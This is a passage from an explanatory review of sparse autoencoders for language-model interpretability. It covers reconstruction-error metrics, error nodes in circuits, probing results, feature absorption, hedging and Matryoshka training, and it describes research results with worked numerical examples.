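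The large component also takes up nearly all of the active latents on tokens with massive activations. In GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B and Qwen 2.5 7B, about 63 of the 64 active latents on these tokens were partly aligned with it. A TopK SAE can build the component from many different sets of latents whose other contributions cancel out, and different training runs produce different sets. Removing one of these latents breaks the cancellation and harms the model's predictions, which makes the latent look important. In five of the models, on average 43 to 48 of the 50 latents that looked most important had no close match in another run.

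As a remedy, Delisle and Tan subtract the first principal component from the activation, train the SAE on the rest, and add the component back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents with a match in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside the first component fell by 33.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B but by less than 5% in the other models they tested, so most of that error has some other cause.

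Massive activations affect the scores of some public SAEs much more than others. For Qwen Scope, the fraction of variance left unexplained outside the first component was typically about 99 times the fraction left unexplained overall. The two fractions were almost equal after Delisle and Tan excluded the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme norms. Qwen Scope's makers had also excluded such activations in training, but did not specify their cutoff. The ratio was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, and between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs. Massive activations are therefore unlikely to explain the results of Engels and colleagues, who used Gemma Scope and Llama Scope and also left out the first 200 tokens of each text.

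## What the lost part does to predictions, circuits and classifiers

The damage from a reconstruction error depends on what the model's later layers do with the missing part, so a small error can do more damage than a large one. Researchers can measure the damage by running the model with the reconstruction in place of the original activations.

### The substitution test

The test runs the same text through the model twice, first normally and then with the SAE's reconstruction replacing the activation at every token at one layer. The later layers' weights are unchanged, so any rise in prediction loss comes from the reconstruction error. If the SAE covers the residual stream, its code is the later layers' only source of information about the text in the second run.

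The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If "dogs" comes next after "raining cats &" and the model gave it a probability of 50%, the loss is 0.69. If the reconstruction lowers that probability to 25%, the loss rises to 1.39.

Since a rise in loss is hard to judge on its own, many papers report the loss recovered instead. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines it as

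loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_clean) / (L_zero − L_clean).

L_clean is the model's normal average loss, L_SAE is its loss with the reconstructions, and L_zero is its loss under zero ablation, which replaces every activation with zeros. A perfect SAE scores 100%, and one that always outputs zeros scores 0%.

Zero ablation is a lenient baseline because it leaves the later layers with almost nothing to work from. Suppose the normal loss is 3 and zero ablation raises it to 13. Suppose also that someone who ignored the text and always predicted tokens by their overall frequency would have a loss of 7. The last column shows the score if that loss replaced L_zero in the formula:

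| Loss with reconstruction | Loss recovered, zero ablation | Loss recovered, frequency baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 99% | 97.5% |
| 3.5 | 95% | 87.5% |
| 4 | 90% | 75% |
| 7 | 60% | 0% |

A reconstruction that destroyed all information about the text could therefore score 60%. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss by this measure when a 16-million-latent SAE was in place, but its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Gao and colleagues prefer the compute comparison because it can be interpreted without a baseline.

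Recent papers such as *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still use the zero-ablation version of loss recovered. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, defines the metric the same way but treats good fidelity at a given sparsity as necessary but not sufficient.

Loss also depends only on the probability of the token that came next. If that token is "dogs", and the reconstruction leaves "dogs" at 50% but moves a 40% probability from "birds" to "hats", the loss stays the same. Many researchers therefore also report the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities for every possible next token with and without the reconstruction, and is zero only if they all match.

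### Are SAE errors worse than random errors?

In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that SAE errors in GPT-2 small seemed unusually harmful. He compared each reconstruction with a random point at the same distance from the original activation. The reconstructions increased the loss and the KL divergence about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer. Shrinkage did not explain the difference. If SAE errors were just noise, they should have done no more harm than random errors of the same size.

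A model's activations vary more in some directions than in others, which makes random directions a questionable baseline for the comparison. Suppose later layers respond to only 8 of 768 dimensions. A random error of length 10 would typically have a length of only about 1 within those 8 dimensions. If an SAE error of the same length had half its squared length there, its length within them would be about 7. The SAE error would do much more harm simply because it lies where activations usually vary.

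Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced Gurnee's result and then tried more realistic baselines. In one, the error pointed along the difference between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. In another, it pointed along the difference between two real activations from other tokens. An earlier attempt at a realistic baseline had moved the activation toward another one, which partly erased the original and so exaggerated the damage.

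With the new baselines, the average KL divergence was generally close to that of the SAE reconstructions. At layer 6, the two were nearly the same for SAEs with a range of L0 values. The match varied considerably between layers, so the new baselines account for most of Gurnee's gap but may not account for all of it. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also found that GPT-2 is more sensitive to changes toward activations it produces than to changes in random directions.

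Lee and Heimersheim's result removes the evidence that SAE errors are unusually harmful for their size. It also means that ordinary SAEs are not especially good at preserving what matters for prediction, since their errors do about as much harm as realistic noise of the same length. This makes sense because their training penalizes the length of the error, not its effect.

End-to-end SAEs are instead trained to minimize the KL divergence between the model's normal predictions and those it makes from the reconstruction. Lee and Heimersheim note that these SAEs tend to have large reconstruction errors but a small effect on predictions. When they lengthened the error vectors, the effect stayed small until a length of around 50 and then rose sharply. However, adding an end-to-end latent's direction to the activation changed the output no more than adding an ordinary SAE latent's direction did.

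### Error nodes in circuits

An average over all text can hide the error's role in a particular behavior. To study a behavior, researchers look for a circuit, a small set of components that together produce it. A circuit built from SAE latents alone can explain only the part of the activation that the SAE reconstructs.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem by including the reconstruction error as a node in the graph, alongside a node for each latent. The reconstruction and the error add up to the original activation, so the model behaves exactly as before. With the error node, the graph accounts for the whole activation, but nobody has interpreted what that node contains.

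They applied the method to subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia 70M. Given "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should assign a higher probability to "does" than to "do", even though the nearest noun is plural. To measure a node's importance, they took its value from the same sentence with the subject's number changed ("The athletes that…"), put it into the original run, and estimated how much the relative probability of the two verbs changed. They defined the circuit as the nodes whose effect exceeded a threshold.

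To check a circuit, they replaced every node outside it with that node's average value, and calculated

faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline).

Each term is the average preference for the correct verb, and the baseline is measured with all nodes replaced by their average values. If the full model's preference is 4, the baseline is 1 and the circuit's preference is 2.5, the faithfulness is 1.5/3 = 0.5. They applied this check only to the last two thirds of each circuit, because the early layers mostly process specific words, which differed between the sentences used to find the circuits and those used to test them.

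About 500 nodes explained most of Gemma's performance, while explaining half of it took about 50,000 neurons. Marks and colleagues point out that this comparison favors the latents. A neuron is a single number, while one error node in Gemma's residual stream is a vector of 2,304 numbers and may contain many features. When they left the residual stream's error nodes out of the circuit, the model's performance on the task collapsed, and adding more latents did not restore it. Leaving out the error nodes of the attention and feed-forward components did less damage, which is unsurprising because the residual stream combines the outputs of all earlier layers.

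The latents were also necessary, since removing a few of the circuit's nodes eliminated the model's performance even when all the errors stayed in place. So the errors contain information necessary for the task, but they don't duplicate the whole computation.

There are several possible explanations of what that something is:

- **Missing features.** The error may contain grammatical features that have no latent in the dictionary.
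- **Unfinished computation.** The model may build up a feature over several layers. An SAE trained on one layer might miss the partial result, even if a later SAE has a latent for the finished feature.
- **Distorted inputs.** Later layers may fail because the reconstruction is unlike any activation they met in training. The error would then matter as a correction, even if it contained no features of its own.

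Error nodes enter a circuit only if swapping in their value from the other sentence changes the model's preference between the verbs, so they must differ between singular and plural subjects. SAE mistakes can also produce such a difference, so it doesn't rule them out, even though it seems to favor the first two explanations. For example, if a "plural subject" feature has strength 5 and its latent only reaches 4, the error contains the remaining 1, although the dictionary has the right direction. Restoring the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately would help distinguish the explanations, but Marks and colleagues did not split their error nodes this way.

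### Classifiers for harmful requests

The substitution test measures whether the model's own later layers can use the reconstruction. Even a simple distortion may degrade those layers' output because they can't adapt to it, whereas a newly trained probe can. If every reconstruction were 10% too short, for example, the probe could learn larger weights. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that a retrained probe's success does not imply that the original model can use the reconstruction. If the probe fails, however, that is strong evidence that the SAE has discarded something or made it harder to read.

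Smith and colleagues ran this kind of test on harmful requests. They trained probes on layer 20 of the chat-tuned Gemma 2 9B, using about 4,000 harmful and harmless prompts. They then tested the probes on about 1,000 similar prompts and on about 3,850 prompts from other sources, with unfamiliar ways of disguising a harmful request or making a harmless one look dangerous. They scored each probe by AUROC, also called AUC, which is the probability that the probe rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

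Linear probes on the full activations were almost perfect, with scores of 1.0 on familiar prompts and over 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. They then trained linear probes on the reconstructions. The scores fell by the following amounts:

| SAE | Drop on familiar prompts | Drop on unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Further trained on chat data | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

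A probe on the original SAE's reconstructions would misrank about 5 in 100 pairs of unfamiliar prompts, compared with fewer than 1 in 1,000 for a probe on the activations. The loss would have been easy to overlook on familiar prompts.

One possible reason is that familiar prompts contain several clues that nearly always occur together. Suppose the activation has one direction for harmful intent and another for a writing style common among the harmful training prompts. If the SAE drops the first and keeps the second, a probe on the reconstruction can rely on style and still do well on similar prompts, but it will fail when a harmful request is written in a different style. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not identify what the reconstruction was missing.

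The probes on a few latents also did worse than probes on the full activations, and they needed about 20 latents just to fit the training prompts. Smith and colleagues had expected these probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because they thought a few meaningful latents would give a probe fewer misleading patterns to learn. They suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, that the SAE may learn the relevant concepts badly or not at all, or that its latents may represent misleading patterns just as well as useful ones.

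The SAE did help the team improve the data. One of the best latents for separating the prompts responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless prompts contained questions. Removing such differences probably helped the linear probes too, since the probes could otherwise have learned to rely on those differences. After seeing these results and those of other groups, the team made basic SAE research a lower priority.

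### Probing on 113 datasets

Harmful intent might be a concept that SAEs handle badly. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested many more concepts, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. These included identifying whether a headline had appeared on the front page and whether one sentence followed logically from another. Most of the experiments used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and the main results also held for Llama 3.1 8B.

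For each task, the probe was a logistic regression trained on the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes. It therefore used only part of the code, and could do badly even if the full reconstruction contained the information needed to tell the classes apart. The study is a more direct measure of how useful the latents are in practice than of how much information the SAE loses.

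The researchers compared SAE probes with five standard methods applied to the full activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks. To avoid choosing methods by their test results, they selected the method with the best validation score for each task, as a practitioner would, and then recorded its score on separate test data. They did this once with only the standard methods available and once with SAE probes added. Adding SAE probes can lower the test score. For example, if an SAE probe scores 0.91 in validation and logistic regression scores 0.90, the practitioner chooses the SAE probe, even if their test scores are 0.88 and 0.89.

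With plenty of balanced training data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. They then looked for harder conditions in which a small set of meaningful latents might be an advantage:

- With as few as two training examples, or with one class making up as little as 5% of the data, adding SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement.
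- With up to half of the training labels randomly flipped, the validation data were unreliable too, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did not do better on average.
- On eight tasks whose test data differed systematically from the training data, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

One of those eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent scored 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French test sentences. It did not respond to the French phrase at all. A researcher who labeled this latent "living room" would have expected it to work in both languages.

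SAE probes also lost much of an apparent advantage when the standard methods were strengthened. SAE probes that used only the last token of each text beat the standard methods on 2.2% of tasks. On a sample of 60 tasks, taking each latent's highest value anywhere in the text raised this to 19.6%, but the standard methods were still using only the last token. Once those methods could also combine information from the whole text, the SAE probes beat them only 8.7% of the time.

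SAE latents did best on a well-known dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it disagreed with the labels really were ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the original labels. On the mislabeled sentences, the single latent was more accurate than a probe with 128 latents, which was much more accurate than logistic regression. On all 1,000 sentences, the three did about equally well. The SAE learned this latent without seeing the labels, which may be why labeling mistakes affected the latent less.

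In another dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues used a punctuation latent to discover that AI-written text usually ended with a period and human text with a space. They could also find both problems with ordinary logistic regression, but the SAE's labeled latents made them easier to notice. Marks and colleagues used the same advantage to improve a classifier. They trained it to recognize professions from data in which gender predicted the answer perfectly, then removed the latents a person judged irrelevant to the task.

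### Explained variance as a guide to behavior

Explained variance can predict how much SAEs affect a model's behavior when the SAEs are otherwise alike. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that squared error and the rise in loss followed a clean power law as long as only the number of latents changed. But at the same squared error and L0, TopK SAEs harmed the model's predictions less than other types did. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight kinds of SAE released over about a year. Newer kinds had generally improved reconstruction at a given sparsity, but probing did not improve by a statistically significant amount.

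In models with massive activations, explained variance may be so close to its maximum that it can barely rise when a sparse autoencoder improves. Yet Delisle and Tan found that handling the dominant component separately reduced the harm to predictions by up to 44% at the same sparsity.

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, found that the two measures moved in opposite directions. Much of a residual stream's content at one layer is already present a few layers earlier, so they predicted each selected layer's activation from the previous selected layer's with a linear map plus a constant. They then trained an SAE only on the part this map did not predict. To reconstruct the full activation, they applied the map to the previous selected layer's reconstruction and added the SAE's output.

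On four layers of Pythia 1.4B, the new SAEs explained 78.0% to 86.4% of the variance, depending on the number of active latents, while ordinary SAEs explained 82.3% to 90.2%. Yet when reconstructions computed from the model's normal activations replaced the activations at all four layers, the model predicted better with the new SAEs at every sparsity level. With 320 active latents per layer, the loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the unmodified model.

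In a harder version of the test, each SAE received activations that earlier replacements had already altered. The new SAEs then did better than ordinary ones with 160 or more active latents, but worse with few. On Gemma 2 9B, tested only with 160 active latents, the new SAEs raised the loss by 0.74 to 1.09, compared with 1.59 to 2.37 for ordinary SAEs. On Pythia, removing a misleading attribute by deleting latents usually worked better with ordinary SAEs.

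The comparison is also slightly unequal, because a reconstruction at the fourth layer uses the codes of all four layers and so can use more latents than an ordinary SAE's reconstruction. The extra latents might explain some of the better predictions, but they make the lower explained variance more surprising.

### When the effects of latents do not add up

Researchers who delete or strengthen several latents often assume that the effects add up. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested this assumption in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. For each prompt, they removed random subsets of the 16 most active latents and measured the model's behavior each time. They then fitted a sum of fixed effects, one per latent, to these measurements. The additivity residual is the share of the variation in behavior that this sum can't explain.

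Suppose two latents can each do the same job. Removing either one alone doesn't change the score, but removing both lowers it by 4. The four possible changes in score are 0, 0, 0 and −4, with a variance of 3. The best sum of individual effects explains 2 of that 3, so the additivity residual is one third.

Summing individual effects usually predicted the order of the combinations well. Across 18 pairings of a model and a behavior, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.978, and including the joint effects of pairs raised it to 0.996. The predictions were less reliable when Ma and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on exam questions by adding the directions of 16 latents. The correlation there was 0.587 with individual effects alone and 0.779 with the joint effects of pairs included.

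They also compared six SAEs at the same place in Gemma 3 1B. Across prompts, unexplained variance was almost unrelated to how often the sum wrongly predicted whether removing latents would raise or lower the score, with rank correlations between −0.11 and −0.01 for three behaviors. The additivity residual was more strongly correlated with these errors, at 0.27 to 0.43.

This is limited evidence against explained variance. Ma and colleagues left the reconstruction error in place throughout, so they did not test how losing it would affect the model's behavior. The additivity residual also had an advantage over explained variance, because it measures how badly the same kind of sum fits. The result shows that a good reconstruction does not guarantee that latents combine predictably, but not that a bad reconstruction is harmless.

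### A certificate of faithfulness

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, propose a certificate for whether an SAE preserves enough of a model's predictive behavior. They first run the SAE on a calibration sample and record every latent that is active at least once. They then build a proxy, which is the original model running on reconstructions that use only those latents. Leaving out corrections for limited test data, the certificate is

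model's loss ≤ proxy's loss + reconstruction loss gap + Δη.

The reconstruction loss gap is the average absolute change in loss when reconstructions replace the activations. The last term covers support mismatch, where a new text requires latents that never appeared in the calibration sample. η is the probability of a mismatch, and Δ is the largest difference in loss that a mismatch could cause. Averaging each prediction with a uniform distribution over all tokens keeps the loss finite.

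The certificate holds if the right-hand side is below the loss of a uniform guess, which is 16.97 bits for Llama 3 8B. With unlimited test data, the totals for four of its layers would be:

| Layer | Proxy's loss | Loss gap | Mismatch term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 0.15 | 26.29 |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 0.88 | 17.05 |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 0.34 | 12.52 |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 7.17 |

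Of the eight layers tested, the certificate can hold at layers 20, 24, 28 and 30, but it cannot hold at layers 4, 8, 12 or 16, however much test data one collects. The later layers had smaller errors, and the rest of the model amplified those errors less. The certificate also held for the one SAE tested on Gemma 2B and for GPT-2 small, where the choice of layer mattered much less.

At layer 4, the reconstructed model's most likely next token matched the original's less than 1% of the time. The failures at early layers may partly reflect how Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal used the SAEs. They kept only the 64 largest latent values on each token, whether or not the SAE had been trained with that rule.

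Passing the test also means little, because a uniform guess is a weak standard. The original Llama model has a loss of 5.29 bits, and a bad reconstruction counts twice, once in the proxy's loss and once in the gap. The certificate can still hold when the reconstruction raises the loss by up to about 5.8 bits per token. An increase of that size divides the typical probability of the correct token by more than 50. At layer 20, where the certificate holds, the reconstructed model's most likely next token matched the original's only 36% of the time.

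## Features that are kept but split, merged or misplaced

A reconstruction can contain a feature even when the latent that researchers expect to represent it is inactive. Neither explained variance nor the substitution test detects this, because nothing is missing from the reconstruction. The problem appears only when someone reads the code one latent at a time, for example to check whether a text involves a certain concept. It arises because training favors sparse codes, and the sparsest code often does not have one latent per feature.

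### Absorption

Suppose a model represents the word "short" with a general feature, "starts with S", and a specific one for the word itself. Both have strength 1 and their directions are at right angles, so the activation is (1, 1). Other words that start with S have only the general feature, so their activation is (1, 0).

With one latent per feature, both latents are active on "short", and the L1 penalty with λ = 1 is 2. If the specific latent's direction is turned halfway toward the general one, to (0.71, 0.71), that latent can reconstruct "short" perfectly on its own with an activation of 1.41. This reduces the penalty from 2 to 1.41.

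For this to work, the general latent must not activate on "short". An encoder direction of (1, −1) ensures this, since it gives 1 on (1, 0) and 0 on (1, 1). The latent still adds exactly the "starts with S" direction, and every word that activates it starts with S, but it misses "short". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. They prove that the penalty falls steadily as the specific latent's direction includes more of the general direction. Their proof lets the specific latent's direction grow longer than 1, which exaggerates the reduction, but the conclusion also holds if its length stays at 1.

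Absorption lowers the general latent's recall, the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent is active. If 100 words start with S and other latents absorb the feature on 20 of them, recall is 80%. Precision, the share of the latent's activations that are correct, is still 100%, so a researcher who checks only the texts that activate the latent will find no mistakes.

The gain in sparsity depends on "short" never occurring without "starts with S". If the specific feature could occur alone, as (0, 1), the merged latent would reconstruct it as (0.5, 0.5). In an artificial test with four features, Chanin and colleagues found that an SAE recovered all of them when they occurred independently. When they made one feature occur only alongside another, absorption appeared between those two, and the other two were unaffected. BatchTopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty, also showed absorption,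 because it frees a place for another latent.

Absorption can also be partial. When the general feature varied in strength, its latent had a value of 1 if the feature occurred alone, but only 0.22 if the specific feature was also present. With both features present, the latent did not activate when the general feature's strength fell to 0.75.

### The first-letter experiments

Spelling is a convenient test for language models because the correct answer is always known. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples of words with their first letters, followed by a new word. They trained a probe for each letter on the activations at the new word. Then, in each Gemma Scope SAE, they found the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to each probe's. No SAE's latents matched the probes' accuracy. The latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and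 the reverse in SAEs with a high L0.

One layer 3 SAE had a clear "starts with S" latent with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81 out of 1. If its precision was perfect, it missed about a third of the words starting with S. It missed "short", for example, where a latent for variants of that word was active instead. This latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

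Chanin and colleagues then set each latent to zero in turn and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to the other letters. Zeroing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. Once they had taken the probe's direction out of this latent, zeroing it had little effect. The model had therefore been using the S component of the "short" latent.

To measure how common this is, they counted words that the probe classified correctly while all the main latents for the letter were inactive. A word counted as absorbed if one other latent had a much larger effect than the rest and pointed slightly in the probe's direction. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. The count is probably too low, since it excludes partial absorption and cases where several latents share the feature. The method also does not work after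 layer 17, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer.

### SAEBench's absorption score

*SAEBench* replaces the removal experiment with a calculation that works at any layer. For each word that the probe classifies correctly, let M be the main latents' total contribution along the probe's direction, and A the total of the positive contributions from other latents. Then

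absorption score = A / (A + M).

The score is zero if the main latents already account for all of the activation's component in that direction. Here are three invented cases:

| Word | Component in the activation | M | A | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| snow | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| sand | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0.33 |
| short | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The SAE's score is the average, here 0.44. (Published charts show 1 minus this number, so that higher is better.) Unlike the original count, this score includes partial and shared absorption, but it may overstate absorption. With the benchmark's settings, any latent with a positive contribution counts toward A, even if its direction overlaps the probe's only by chance, and negative contributions are not subtracted. The score is therefore better for comparing SAEs than for estimating how often absorption happens.

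Absorption worsened with dictionary size for every type of SAE that *SAEBench* tested, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. A higher L0 reduced it.

### Splitting

If specific latents absorb a general feature on every input where it occurs, the general latent is never active and disappears from the dictionary. Suppose commas, periods and question marks each have their own feature plus a shared "punctuation" feature. A wide SAE can give each mark one latent that includes the punctuation direction, which reduces the sparsity penalty from 2 to 1.41 per token. The reconstruction is still perfect, but no latent represents punctuation in general.

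This is an extreme case of feature splitting, in which several narrower latents in a large SAE replace one latent from a small SAE. Splitting is often harmless. In one layer 0 SAE, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and tokens starting with an uppercase "L", which anyone who finds both can combine.

They measured splitting with a probe on a letter's best latent, then on its best two, and so on. If an extra latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of a split. For "L", the second latent added about 0.08. *SAEBench* uses the same rule to choose its main latents, which keeps ordinary splits from being counted as absorption.

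*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that in an SAE twice the size of a smaller one, only a third of the latents represented new concepts. The rest represented concepts similar to those of the smaller SAE, but more sparsely. However, Peng and colleagues found that most of a small SAE's directions reappear in larger ones, so splitting does not remove every broad feature.

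A high penalty can have the opposite effect when several members of a family are present at once. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider an activation with k members, each of which adds a shared family direction and a specific part of strength α. Separate latents for the members cost kλ under a penalty on the count and leave no error. A single family latent costs λ but loses all the specific parts, which adds kα² to the squared error. The family latent is therefore cheaper if

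λ > α²k / (k − 1).

For three fruits with specific parts of strength 0.5, the cutoff is 0.375. With only one fruit present, using the family latent never gives a lower loss. Zhang and colleagues also call this absorption, although here the general latent displaces the specific ones. Trained TopK SAEs came close to the predicted cutoff in 12 of 16 artificial settings. The evidence from the language model Pythia 160M is less direct, because it concerns how closely dictionary directions match families and their members rather than which latents are active.

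### Composition

Training can also merge features when neither implies the other. Suppose every input shows a red or blue shape that is either a triangle or a square, and the four features have directions at right angles. An autoencoder with four latents could give each color and shape its own latent, but two latents would then be active on every input, for a sparsity penalty of 2. If the four latents instead stand for "red triangle", "red square", "blue triangle" and "blue square", only one is active on each input and the penalty is 1.41.

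Representing ten colors and ten shapes takes 20 latents if each color and shape has its own, and 100 if each combination does, so composition is more feasible in a larger dictionary. Composition also depends on colors and shapes nearly always occurring together. If red often occurred without a shape, the dictionary would need another latent for red alone.

Combined latents that share a feature have similar directions. Latents for "red triangle" and "red square" have a cosine similarity of 0.5, whereas separate latents for color and shape have a similarity of 0. Bussmann and colleagues therefore measure composition by averaging, across all latents, each one's highest similarity with any other. This measure is indirect because absorption also raises it, as with the general and specific latents in the "short" example, which have a similarity of 0.71. Some of the model's own features may also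 be similar.

A more direct method is to train a second SAE on the dictionary directions of the first. Chanin and colleagues describe an earlier result in which this method split an "Einstein" latent into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

### Hedging

The sparsity rule causes absorption, splitting and composition, but latents can also mix features because the dictionary has too few latents. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call this feature hedging (*Feature Hedging*, 2025). In the rain and wind example, by contrast, the dictionary had a latent for each feature, but too few could be active at once.

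In one of their examples, an SAE with a single latent has to represent a general and a specific feature. The general feature occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with the specific one on 10%. If the latent points exactly along the general feature, the average squared error is 0.1. Turning it about 17 degrees toward the specific feature lowers the error to 0.07. In the earlier example, this would mean that the reconstruction of every word that starts with S includes about 0.28 of the "short" feature.

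A higher L1 penalty does not prevent this, because the latent is active on the same inputs either way. The penalty did prevent hedging between features that were only mildly correlated, where mixing would have made the latent active more often. When two features tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature, and the penalty again made no difference. When the features were independent, the latent did not include the other feature, but the decoder bias picked up that feature's average.

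To measure hedging in language models, the researchers trained an SAE, added 64 latents, and trained both versions on another 250 million tokens. If an old latent's direction included part of a missing feature's direction, it should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. The hedging degree measures how much more the old latents' directions changed along the new latents' directions than along random ones. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the hedging degree was much higher in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer. It was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the largest size tested.

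In a separate test that added one latent, the new latent responded to style sheets in web pages. Of the old latents, the one that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used to link style sheets, among other things.

Absorption gets worse as the dictionary grows, while hedging gets worse as it shrinks, so changing the size cannot eliminate both.

### When one feature needs several dimensions

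Unlike the features described so far, some features need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to calculate, for example, which day comes three days after Saturday.

If a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle of radius 1, an SAE can encode them with four latents, one for each end of two perpendicular axes. A day that falls between two axes then activates two latents, and their activations sum to as much as 1.41. With seven latents, each pointing at one day, every day activates a single latent with a value of 1. Training penalizes the sum of activations, so it tends to favor one latent per day, an arrangement researchers call tiling the circle. The angles between the latents'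 directions preserve the order of the days, but a researcher looking only at the "Monday" latent would not see that it belongs to a circle.

Tiling becomes expensive if every point on the circle matters. With one active latent at a time, seven evenly spaced latents leave a distance of up to 0.43 between a point and its reconstruction. Reducing this to 0.1 takes about 32 latents, and 0.01 takes about 315. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general lower bound. For a d-dimensional feature with at most k < d active latents, the number required grows at least as fast as

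(1/ε)^((d − k)/k),

where ε is the permitted error relative to the feature's strength. With three dimensions and one active latent, ten times the accuracy takes about 100 times as many latents. If enough latents can be active, a few axes are sufficient, but Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the L1 penalty still rewards adding more directions.

Trained SAEs seem to tile such shapes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found that individual latents responded to limited regions, while many latents together captured the geometry. In Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents that respond to month names. The 12 that contributed most to the representation of months accounted for only 28% of the selected latents' activity.

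One proposal is to replace single latents with groups of six directions and limit how many groups are active. In Mistral 7B, one group contained the whole circle of months. On GPT-2, a linear classifier using one group identified which member of a family was present, such as which weekday, 86% of the time, compared with at most 69% using up to six ordinary latents. The groups recovered slightly less of the loss, 98.7% instead of 99.6% or more, and written explanations predicted their activity less well.

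Tiling may matter less if the points between the days have no meaning in the model. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reports that the circles do represent time continuously. But an activation might also fall between Monday and Tuesday because the surrounding text shifts the representations of all seven days. To separate the two explanations, *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) takes natural texts that end in a weekday and substitutes each of the other days without changing the context. If the days are seven separate points, seven latents describe them reasonably well, although their order still matters for weekday arithmetic.

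### What Matryoshka training repairs

In a Matryoshka SAE, the smallest group of latents has to reconstruct the activation on its own. Suppose this group contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent. If the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on "short", the group's squared error is 2 instead of 1. The training loss therefore penalizes this failure to fire, which in an ordinary SAE just reduces the number of active latents.

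Bussmann and colleagues compare ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs on a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one that activated on female words, including "she", "girl" and names. In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a latent for "Lily", but its general latent for female words still activated on the name.

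They then compared Matryoshka SAEs with ordinary BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, both with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

Training with five nested groups took about 50% longer. The lower explained variance did little harm to the model's predictions, especially at higher L0.

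The improvement may not carry over to other models and settings. In Dalili and Mahdavi's comparison on GPT-2, with an L0 of 120, a letter's main latents were essentially silent in 21% of cases for BatchTopK SAEs, and Matryoshka SAEs did no better. *SAEBench* also found that Matryoshka SAEs often lost their advantage on its tests when L0 was above 200. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nothing in the method guarantees that different training runs will find the same features.

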